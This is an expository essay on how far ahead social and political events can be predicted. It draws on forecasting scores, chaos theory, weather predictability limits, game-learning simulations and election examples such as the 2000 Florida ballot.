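# How far ahead social and political events can be predicted, even with unlimited intelligence

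## What it means to predict a social event, and what could set the limit

Political questions about the same 25-year period can range from fairly easy to hopeless to predict. In 1997 nobody could have named the person who would be president of the United States in 2022, but plenty of people could have said that Pakistan and North Korea were more likely than Ireland or Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons by then. Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use roughly this contrast to explain why they asked forecasters about borders and nuclear weapons but not about presidents.

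Forecasts of human affairs go wrong partly because forecasters have poor data and reason badly from it. Effort and ingenuity can fix those problems, but they can't help when an outcome depended on something nobody could have found out in time. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, compare predicting the return of a comet with predicting the roll of a die. More work makes the comet's predicted date more exact, but even a perfect forecaster can only give each face of a fair die a one in six chance. How far ahead a predictor of unlimited intelligence could forecast politics depends on how much of politics is like the die roll.

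### Kinds of target

Predictions about the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, a forecaster could try to predict who will be the American president in 25 years, which party that person will belong to, or whether the country will still elect presidents.

Predictions that name a person are usually the hardest. The forecaster has to pick one individual out of millions, and the right answer depends on a long chain of earlier contests and accidents, most of which could go more than one way. Predicting a dated event, such as a coup in a given country before a given day, takes only a yes or a no, but the date makes it hard. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, point out that predicting whether somebody will have a child is a different problem from predicting when, with a different amount of unavoidable error. Changing the horizon, the time between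 a forecast and the event, also changes the problem and its unavoidable error. How a person will vote at the next election is easier to predict than how they will vote three elections later.

A longer horizon can also make prediction easier. Suppose a disaster has an independent 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one in a century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, as Tetlock and colleagues calculate for a hypothetical risk of nuclear war. If the question is whether the disaster will happen at all, "no" is a safe answer for a single year, and "yes" is nearly as safe for 300 years, when the chance is about 95%. The question is hardest for a window of about 69 years, where the chance passes one half. The year of the disaster remains unpredictable however long the window is.

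The rate of an event, meaning how many times it happens in a given period, can be predictable even when the individual events are not. If each of 100 countries has a one-in-ten chance of a coup in some decade, and the coups are independent, the total will usually fall between about 7 and 13, though nobody can say which countries will have them. But a world war or a financial crisis affects many countries at once, and then the total is about as uncertain as the war or crisis itself.

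Slow-moving variables are quantities that change rarely or gradually, such as borders, population or the number of nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues used only variables that changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, so that the answers were neither obvious nor a matter of luck. The least demanding prediction is of a broad direction, such as whether a country's population will be older in 2050, without saying by how much.

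Much of the disagreement over whether social life is predictable comes from switching between these targets. Martin and colleagues criticize advocates of new methods for treating success on an easy case, such as predicting a film's box-office revenue a few days ahead, as evidence about a hard one, such as predicting the next blockbuster months ahead. They also criticize sceptics who conclude from the failure to foresee revolutions that predictive modelling is useless in general.

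### Scoring a probability

Few of these questions have certain answers, so careful forecasters give probabilities. A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right, so judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and a scoring rule. The usual rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

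A forecast's score means little until you compare it with the score of a simple baseline. Suppose ten countries might acquire nuclear weapons within some period, and one does. A forecaster who predicts "no change" for all ten scores 0.1. A second gives every country 10%, the base rate (how often such events happen), and scores 0.09. A third, who has studied the subject, gives 40% to each of two countries and 2% to each of the other eight, and scores 0.052 if one of those two acquires the weapons. Skill is how much better a forecast is than such a baseline. The informed forecaster's error is about 42% lower than the base-rate forecaster's.

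The choice of questions can make the comparison misleading. If Tetlock and colleagues had asked about all of the world's roughly 200 states, including Fiji and Iceland, the base rate would have been close to zero. If one state in 200 acquired nuclear weapons, predicting "no change" for every state would score 0.005, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge. The baseline can also be too strong. A base rate calculated from the forecast period itself contains information that nobody had when the forecasts began, so it is hard to beat.

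### The error that no forecaster can remove

Now suppose that, given all the information anyone could obtain, an event's true probability is q, and that a forecaster states the probability f. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the score is f². The expected Brier score is therefore

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q − 2qf + f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

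where the last step only adds and subtracts q². The term (f − q)² is the forecaster's own error, and it vanishes when f equals q. The term q(1 − q) does not contain f at all. It is the irreducible part: no forecaster, however clever, can expect to score below it.

If q is 0.6, the irreducible part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is the expected score of a forecaster who says 60%, while one who says 90% has an expected score of 0.24 + 0.3² = 0.33. On any single question, though, the overconfident forecaster has a 60% chance of looking better, scoring 0.01 against 0.16. It takes about forty independent questions of this kind before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard deviation. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, only 0.01 worse than the best possible forecaster.

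A small margin over the baseline can thus mean a poor forecaster or a hard question. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes a measure that separates the two, called "completeness". It is the improvement a model makes over a baseline, divided by the largest improvement anyone could make with the same information. In the example, a forecaster who says 53% would score about 0.245 on average. That removes only 2% of the know-nothing forecaster's error, but it is half of the possible improvement.

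Measuring completeness requires knowing q, but history runs only once. A simulation can be rerun. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused computer games and a disease simulation at a chosen moment, then replayed the continuation a thousand times with different random numbers. For yes-or-no questions about the games, they took q to be the share of replays in which an event occurred. They then scored AI models by (f − q)² alone on questions of middling probability. They acknowledge that some of the apparent error may reflect missing information, because q depends on the complete saved state of the simulation, while the AI models saw only a written report of it. But some of the error was plainly avoidable, since in the disease simulation only 7 of 24 AI models beat a standard epidemic equation that used nothing beyond the report.

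### What q means if the world is deterministic

The classic statement of perfect foresight comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every thing in it at one instant, and could analyse all of it. For this intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Every q is then 0 or 1, so q(1 − q) is always zero, and it may seem that there can be no irreducible part in a deterministic world.

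Laplace's own account of probability shows why that does not follow for anyone else. Of three urns, A, B and C, one holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. A person who knows only this should give a ball from C a one in three chance of being black. The chance should rise to one half if the person learns that A holds white balls, and to certainty if they learn that B does too, although nothing in the urns has changed. Learning that A holds white balls also raises the irreducible part from 0.22 to 0.25. New information can do that in a particular case, but not on average. If A had held black balls, C would certainly have held white ones, and the irreducible part would have fallen to zero. Weighting the two possible results by their chances gives an average of 0.17.

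A coin flip is a physical example of this. In the standard model, coin flipping is deterministic, and the apparent randomness comes entirely from small differences in the launch. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips by 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coin landed on the side it started from 50.8% of the time. Seeing the starting side therefore changes an observer's q for heads from 0.5 to either 0.508 or 0.492, which lowers the best possible Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2499. Knowing who is flipping can help more, since one participant's coins landed on the starting side in 60% of 2,800 flips. An observer who could measure the launch exactly would have a q of 0 or 1.

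In a deterministic world, then, q is the share of possible states of the world that lead to the event, considering only states that fit the obtainable information. It is hard to decide how to weight those states, especially for a one-off event such as a particular election, and philosophers disagree about whether the resulting numbers are objective chances. The formula requires only a probability that better reasoning from the same information could not improve. It also matters little whether determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and others are not, and that for finite predictors inside the world, determinism and predictability "are simply not logically connected at all".

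### What unlimited intelligence would and would not remove

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, that is still subject to the laws of physics. This definition is generous, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no intelligence embedded in a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. But it is useful because any limit on what such a superintelligence can predict also applies to less capable predictors.

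Unlimited intelligence removes errors of reasoning and calculation. Astronomy offers an example of how calculation can make a prediction more precise. Edmond Halley recognised the comet of 1682 as one that astronomers had seen before, and expected it to return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then laboriously calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on the comet, and narrowed this to a date near the beginning of April 1759.

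Yan and Rahal divide avoidable error into a wrong model of how inputs produce outcomes, poor measurement of the inputs, and poor measurement of the outcome. A perfect reasoner would have the best model the data allow and could infer some unmeasured facts from the traces they leave, but it could not infer a fact that left no trace in anything it had seen. It would therefore face less uncertainty than today's forecasters do with the same data, and less still if it had all the data anyone could gather. Only the uncertainty that remained even with all that data would be irreducible in the strict sense.

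*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) treats irreducible error as a property of the prediction task alone, whatever method the forecaster uses. Yan and Rahal reply that an outcome is not unpredictable just because it is hard to predict with the data we can measure now, since nobody knows what people will be able to measure later. They also say we can never know whether a forecast has reached the irreducible error. That seems right for events that happen once, because a forecaster's long-run score sets only an upper limit on the irreducible error.

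Some uncertainty would remain even if a forecaster had every obtainable fact. Every instrument has finite precision, and in some systems small errors grow exponentially. Much of what decides political events is hidden, sometimes deliberately, as with a secret weapons programme, and sometimes because the person who will decide has not yet thought about the matter. Heninger and Johnson also list thermal noise and quantum effects as sources of uncertainty, but these matter to a forecast of human affairs only if something amplifies them to the scale of human action.

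A predictor that is part of the world it predicts faces a further obstacle. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that even in a deterministic universe no collection of known facts, however large, settles what happens next, because something outside the collection could always interfere. The predictor would also have to know that nothing has been left out, which it can never establish from inside the universe. For an election, the risk of an unnoticed influence from deep space is negligible. Ismael's other argument, which is much more relevant to politics, concerns a box with a red and a green light, wired to flash the opposite colour to the one the predictor tells it to expect. More computing power does not help a predictor that must announce its answer to the box, and people can also hear a forecast and act against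 it.

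## How small errors grow until prediction fails

In the early 1960s Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to repeat part of an earlier run of a simple computer weather model. According to the American Physical Society, he typed in the starting numbers from a printout, which showed three decimal places where the computer's memory held six. He entered one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The equations had no randomness, so identical numbers would have produced identical weather. With these small differences, the new run drifted away from the old one until the two no longer resembled each other.

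Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, explained why small errors grow in systems that stay within bounds but never repeat themselves. Such a system eventually comes back very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow nearly the same course as last time, over and over. Since it does not repeat itself, small differences must grow. The argument applies to the atmosphere, but Lorenz (1982) pointed out that we cannot infer from the lack of repetition how far ahead the uncertainty becomes large.

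### The horizon formula

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error at the start is δ₀, the error after a time t is

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

The number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. After a time of 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, the error has grown by a factor of about 2.7. Now suppose that a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size Δ, and call the time when this happens T. Then

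Δ = δ₀e^(λT), so λT = ln(Δ/δ₀), and T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

T is the forecast's horizon. The formula assumes a perfect model and perfect calculation, so it describes a forecaster of unlimited intelligence. Such a forecaster cannot change λ, which is a property of the system, or Δ, which depends on how much error the user can tolerate. It can only reduce δ₀, by building better instruments or inferring more from their readings.

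The prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so better measurements extend it slowly. Suppose errors double every three days, and the first measurement is a thousand times more precise than the forecast needs to be. An error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold, so the horizon is about 30 days. Making the measurement a million times more precise adds about twenty doublings, or 60 days, and a further millionfold improvement adds another 60 days. In any system that follows the formula, a millionfold improvement adds ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, Lyapunov times, however precise the measurement already was. Heninger and Johnson call this pattern logarithmic returns.

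An error stops growing exponentially once it becomes large. It levels off at the typical difference between two states of the system picked at random, and from then on a detailed forecast is no better than a guess. The best probability to give an event is its base rate, such as the share of April days on which it rains in some town.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how far ahead a ball's path can be predicted on an idealised table, where the ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. If two balls approach the same disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit its curved surface at points where it faces in directions that differ by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle, so the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart when they reach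 the next disk. Since 2L/R is 5, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

Each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by about 5, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If two balls were launched an atom's width apart, one could then hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it completely. A launch precise to a tenth of a millimetre allows prediction for about three bounces, and atomic precision, which is a million times finer, adds only about nine more. Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict much further because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more exactly would make its velocity less certain.

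Heninger also concludes that nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy if they cannot predict what will happen. But some people are very good at pinball. As Heninger acknowledges, professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to the flippers, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. The twelve-bounce limit is therefore a poor guide to how many points a player can score. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to such arguments, objects that the same reasoning would imply that humans cannot plan either. It adds that rapid vibration can hold a chaotic double pendulum upright, so controlling a system does not always require predicting how it would move if left alone. These objections seem right about skill, but they do not change the twelve-bounce limit on prediction.

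### When better measurement stops helping

In the chaos that Lorenz described in 1963, each improvement in measurement lets a forecaster predict somewhat further ahead, and if the measurements could keep improving, there would be no limit to how far. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in some fluids, two slightly different states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, and that making the initial difference smaller cannot extend that time beyond a fixed limit.

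A fluid moves on many scales at once. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that errors in forecasting a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Small motions disturb larger ones, so an error in an eddy spreads to the cloud and then to the whole weather system.

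Palmer illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and ignores any variation inside a box. Suppose it can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead, and that the observations are perfect, so the only errors come from what happens inside the boxes. Halving the size of the boxes confines the errors to smaller motions. If errors in those motions double twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

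7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the horizon. λ was constant in the horizon formula, but here it rises as the error shrinks to smaller scales, so each improvement extends the horizon by less than the one before.

The total is finite only if errors keep growing faster at smaller scales. If they doubled equally fast at every scale, each halving would add another seven days, without limit. Which case applies depends on how the energy of motion is divided between large and small swirls. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* finds a finite horizon where energy falls off gently towards small scales (as the −5/3 power of the number of waves per unit of distance), and an unlimited one where it falls off steeply (as the −3 power). The main objection to Lorenz's calculation is that it emphasised the gentle decline, while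 theory and observation support the steep one for large weather systems.

Small-scale errors may also matter less in practice than errors in the large-scale pattern. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that these large-scale errors may often be the limit on regional weather forecasts. If so, better large-scale observations could still extend how far ahead those forecasts are useful.

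Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, put a finite limit on how far ahead a flow can be predicted. Lorenz's calculation used a simpler equation for two-dimensional flow.

### How far ahead weather is predictable

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the limit of about two weeks for weather forecasts to the 1960s, when researchers found that errors doubled in five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere and extrapolated the limit from that rate. Most estimates since then have used the same basic method. A researcher runs a model from two nearly identical starting states and treats the difference between the runs as the error a forecaster would make by mistaking one state for the other.

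In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), Lorenz combined such runs with the argument about small scales. Errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day, they cause errors in the large-scale weather of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind speed. These larger errors then double every three days, so an error of one degree would reach 16 degrees after another 12 days if nothing slowed its growth. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day weather cannot be predicted more than a few weeks ahead.

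Later estimates are mostly somewhat longer. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend forecast skill outside the tropics to about 15 days. In Judt's more detailed simulations, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts can extend skill to about 23 days.

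Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes a much higher estimate by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth. Sunlight carries unpredictable quantum noise into the atmosphere, and they argue that all information about the starting state is gone once incoming energy has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere, which takes about 129 days. Their method does not track how errors grow in the meantime, so this figure is an upper limit, and the true horizon could be far shorter.

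Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit against real weather using GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would reduce the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, fitting two days of weather at first and eventually 14. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days.

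The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In the 32-day experiments, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal weather. They still had some detectable skill at 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

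Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to find better starting conditions. The 27.5 days also fall within the 32 days of weather they fitted. Still, the adjustments did more than reproduce the weather they were fitted to. The starting conditions contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather, and the forecasts fitted to 14 days stayed more accurate than ordinary ones until close to day 30.

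Part of the improvement, however, came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data, which explains part of the gap. The adjustments were also mostly specific to each date, since adding the average adjustment to every set of starting conditions reduced errors by only 1% to 2%.

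GraphCast's atmosphere may also be less chaotic than the real one. *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) found that none of the AI weather models it tested reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The team trained AI models on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, learned a version of the system in which errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. It also forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately than a model trained on everything.

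Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance the weather by different amounts of time per step, showed a similar trade-off. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, although small errors grew more like they do in physics-based models with the one-hour steps. This comparison is less clean because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, which gives it more chances to add errors of its own.

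Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just GraphCast's version of it, and suggest that errors at small scales may have only a weak effect on large ones. But the experiment does not rule out another explanation. Because the search used the later weather, it could have adjusted the large-scale starting state to imitate the effects of small disturbances that nobody could have measured. The model would then have a good starting state that no observer could have found in time. The experiment weakens the case for a hard two-week ceiling, but it does not show that anyone could forecast a month ahead.

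### What remains predictable

Beyond the horizon for daily weather, a forecaster can still predict that July in Chicago will be warmer than January. Lorenz explained in a 1975 paper that the daily and yearly cycles are highly predictable by simple extrapolation. Sea surface temperature also helps, because it influences the weather but changes more slowly. It can shift the odds for a whole season, even though the weather on any one day remains unknown. A forecaster can also say with near certainty that no ice age will begin within a century.

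Forecasters can also estimate probabilities when exact prediction fails. Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. How far the results spread apart shows how predictable the atmosphere is at that time, and the share of runs that produce a storm gives an estimate of its probability. Palmer reports that relief agencies now use such estimates to send food, medicine and shelter before a disaster, once the probability passes a threshold they set in advance.

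Lorenz separated two questions about climate. The first is what will happen in sequence, such as whether the next winter will be colder than usual. The second is how the statistics of the weather would differ if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Answering the second requires a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of those statistics given the doubling. It does not require predicting whether the doubling will happen or in what order warm and cold days will come.

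Lorenz argued that if a system never repeats itself, even its averages eventually become unpredictable, although they may stay predictable for much longer than the details. In a hypothetical case, yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

Some systems keep one set of statistics for a long time and then switch to another, even without an outside cause. Lorenz called them "almost intransitive" and mentioned a conjecture that the climate is one of them, moving between ice ages and warmer periods. Heninger and Johnson describe other systems whose statistics drift chaotically or depend on how the system started. In such systems, a base rate from one period can be badly wrong for the next, even if it comes from a long record. Lorenz noted that standard weather observations all come from a warm period between ice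 ages, so relationships found in them may not hold during an ice age.

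## Whether societies behave chaotically

Nobody has equations that describe a society the way meteorologists' equations describe the atmosphere. Researchers have instead built simplified models of conflict and competition, searched economic records for signs of chaos, and traced how particular accidents grew into public events.

### Arms races

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who also studied war, modelled an arms race with two simple equations. In his model, each country responds to the threat from its enemy, the burden of its own military spending, and its grievances (*Chaos and the arms race*, Physics World, 1998). A model of two quantities that change continuously can't be chaotic. It can only produce growth, decay or a stalemate, which may be cyclic (MacKay, *When Lanchester Met Richardson*, 2020).

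In 1984 the physicist Alvin Saperstein proposed a model that moves in steps and can be chaotic. Faber and Koppelaar (1995), in *Chaos theory and social science*, explain the idea with a single equation. If y is a country's level of arms, on a scale from 0 to 1, and b is the strength of the response, then

next y = 4b × y × (1 − y)

Saperstein used two such equations, so that each country's next level depends on its rival's current level. If both countries start at the same level and respond in the same way, both follow the single equation. When b is below 0.75, y settles at a constant value. Between 0.75 and about 0.86, y alternates between two values. Above that, the cycles lengthen, and chaos appears above about 0.89. With b at 1, a starting value of 0.300 leads to 0.04 after ten steps, while 0.301 leads to 0.62.

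The chaos depends on the assumption that a government builds more arms as its rival's arsenal grows, but only up to a point, after which it builds fewer, so a country facing an enormous arsenal builds very little. Other assumptions give more stable results. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to Richardson's model and derives conditions under which the arms race is stable. One possible outcome is a chronic arms race that neither grows without limit nor ends.

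Later models added more politics. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, combined countries' weapons with their goodwill or malice towards each other, and represented the outbreak of war by the onset of chaos. Faber and Koppelaar object that no established theory connects chaos to war. They also say that Saperstein's 1984 paper and a successor by Grossmann and Mayer-Kress (1989), *Chaos in the international arms race*, left open how closely their models match real arms races. Even a good fit would leave the motive unclear, since a country that wants to dominate its rival and one that only fears domination can produce the same spending figures. These models show that an arms race could be chaotic, without establishing that this has ever happened.

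### Players who never settle down

A more general approach is to generate thousands of games at random and see how often the players settle into stable behaviour. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players with 50 possible moves each. A random table, fixed for the whole game, gave each player's payoff for every combination of moves. The players learned from experience by keeping a score Q for each move:

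new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

Each player then chose a move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). Here α is the rate at which players forget old results, and β is how strongly they favour moves with high scores. Nothing in the simulation was random once the payoffs were fixed.

Players with short memories usually settled on fixed strategies, especially when one player's gain was the other's loss. Players with long memories often failed to settle, particularly when their payoffs were unrelated. Some cycled through strategies, and many behaved chaotically. A player could favor a move for a while and then almost abandon it, with the probability of playing it falling as low as 10⁻⁷².

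The share of games that become chaotic depends on the players' memory, how far their interests conflict, and how many of them there are, so there is no single figure for it. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) calculated where stability ends in games with very many moves. For p players with unrelated payoffs, learning settles only if α/β, with β adjusted for the size of the game, is above √(e(p − 1)). This threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten. As the number of competing players grows without limit, the stable region disappears. Most of the unstable behaviour they simulated was chaotic.

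*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) gives the shares of random games that have cycles of best replies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper is the best reply to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. Among games with 10 moves per player and strongly opposed interests (a correlation of −0.7 between payoffs), 97.3% had at least one such cycle. With 30 moves and unrelated payoffs, 84% had at least one, and 36% had no stable pair of moves. Cycles predicted fairly well how often play failed to settle under six learning rules, including one in which players tried to think a step ahead of their opponents. However, a game with a cycle need not be chaotic, and players sometimes settle despite the cycle.

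Real people may learn in the way that produces chaos. Galla and Farmer report that experiments suggest a ratio α/β of about 0.03, which could put non-zero-sum games in or near the chaotic range, but they warn that those experiments used games with few moves.

It is less clear that real games resemble random ones. Pangallo and colleagues compare their work with Robert May's finding that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they can't be typical of random ones, and human institutions may be just as untypical. The simulated players also never confer, whereas governments and firms negotiate, sign contracts and change the rules when a contest becomes too damaging. The simulations are good evidence that competition among many learners can be unpredictable without outside shocks, but they don't show how much of politics is like that.

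### Looking for chaos in the records

To test for chaos directly, a researcher would use historical data to estimate the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow. The researcher would look for pairs of moments when, say, the economy was in nearly the same state, then measure how quickly its later paths separated. If the paths separate exponentially on average, the exponent is positive and the system may be chaotic.

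But random shocks also separate nearby paths. Two similar years will lead to different results if an oil embargo follows one of them. To distinguish the effect of shocks from chaos, a researcher has to follow the separation while it is still tiny, but errors in economic statistics hide differences that small. Faber and Koppelaar describe the same problem in a simpler test. If the equation for y above generated some data exactly, a plot of each value against the next would trace a smooth curve. Noise scatters the points until it is hard to tell whether they follow a curve.

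Short records make it harder to predict a system from its past. Suppose two quantities describe the state of an economy, and two states match if both quantities agree to within a tenth of their range. There are then roughly 100 different states, and 75 years of quarterly figures provide 300 observations, about three for each state. With ten quantities, there are ten billion states, and the record will probably never contain a close match. For this reason, Galla and Farmer suggest that nobody could learn to predict the most complicated chaotic games from any reasonable amount of data on past play.

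The economists William Baumol and Jess Benhabib, in a 1989 review quoted by Faber and Koppelaar, called the evidence for chaos in economics "only suggestive". In *Is There Chaos in the World Economy?*, Shintani and Linton (2003) developed a formal test and applied it to the national output of several countries. In many cases they could reject a positive Lyapunov exponent, which would have indicated chaos, but they warned that short samples and noise could have affected the results.

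AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) cites some evidence of chaos in financial markets but describes it as doubtful, partly because traders who found a pattern would profit from it until it disappeared. Its clearest evidence of chaos in interactions between people comes from road traffic. There is even less data on wars than on economies. *War: Origins and Effects* (2014) calculates exponents of 1.02 and 2.51 from two pairs of wars that began with similar size and intensity. Two selected pairs can't establish an average rate of growth, and the paper acknowledges that other similar pairs do not have positive exponents.

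These tests therefore leave the question open. If the fluctuations come from chaos inside the economy, a forecaster of unlimited intelligence could extend the horizon by measuring the economy better, but only slowly, by the logarithmic formula. If they come from outside shocks, the forecaster would have to predict the shocks.

### From chance to presidents

Human conception shows more concretely, without equations for society, that small causes can have large public effects. A man releases around a hundred million sperm or more at once, each carrying different genes, and a slight change in timing or movement can change which one fertilizes the egg. A couple delayed by a minute may therefore have a different child, possibly of a different sex.

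A small disturbance changes the details of the weather everywhere within weeks, and the weather affects when people travel, work and go to bed. Within a few months, almost every new conception in the world would probably involve a different sperm than it would have otherwise. Nearly everyone born more than about a year after the disturbance would be a different person, though the number of births would hardly change.

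This puts a firm limit on how far ahead future leaders can be named. American presidents have typically taken office in their mid-fifties, so there is about an even chance that the president 55 years from now has not yet been conceived. No information available today could identify such a person. Practically every possible president 90 years from now has yet to be conceived.

Twenty-five years before a president's term, the future president is already an adult. Joe Biden, the president in 2022, was a 54-year-old senator in 1997. The difficulty is predicting the contests and accidents on the way to office. If there are ten such steps, and the best possible forecaster could give each an 80% chance of going the right way, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 70% per step, it is under 3%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why even a perfect forecaster might have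 a long list of candidates and no favourite.

Very small causes can decide some of the steps. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 because he carried Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Palm Beach County used a "butterfly" ballot, which listed candidates on two facing pages with a single column of punch holes between them. Wand, Shotts and colleagues (2001) estimated in *The Butterfly Did It* that this layout led more than 2,000 Democrats to vote by mistake for Pat Buchanan, a minor candidate. Buchanan's share of the county's election-day votes was four times his share of its absentee votes, which people cast on a different kind of ballot. No other county in Florida had a significant gap like this.

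Weather can have effects of a similar size. Gomez, Hansford and Krause (2007), in *The Republicans Should Pray for Rain*, found that an inch of rain reduces turnout in presidential elections by a little under one percentage point. In a county with 500,000 eligible voters, a one-point drop is 5,000 votes. If those votes would have split 60% to 40%, the favoured party loses a net 1,000 votes, nearly twice Bush's margin. Nobody could have forecast rain on election day a year ahead, so some uncertainty about a race that close would remain even for a forecaster who knew every voter's opinions.

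The brain might also amplify chance. AI Impacts reports that individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, with small differences growing in less than a second. But researchers disagree about whether ordinary activity in the whole brain is chaotic, and nobody has shown that molecular noise regularly changes what a person decides.

### The historians' dispute

Historians and philosophers argued in the 1990s about whether such stories make history chaotic. George Reisch, in *Chaos, History, and Narrative* (1991), considered the view that historians should explain events as scientists do, by deducing them from general laws and earlier conditions. If history is chaotic, a deduction across a long period would require impossibly exact knowledge of the starting conditions. Reisch concluded that historians have to explain long developments in short steps, which is what a narrative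 does. The economic historian McCloskey argued in the same year, in *History, Differential Equations, and the Problem of Narration*, that chaos is a problem for narrative too, because if tiny events can have huge effects, a historian cannot easily tell which of the countless tiny events mattered.

Paul Roth and Thomas Ryckman replied in *Chaos, Clio, and Scientistic Illusions of Understanding* (1995) that the comparison with chaos theory fails because chaos is a property of particular equations, and historians have no such equations for the past.

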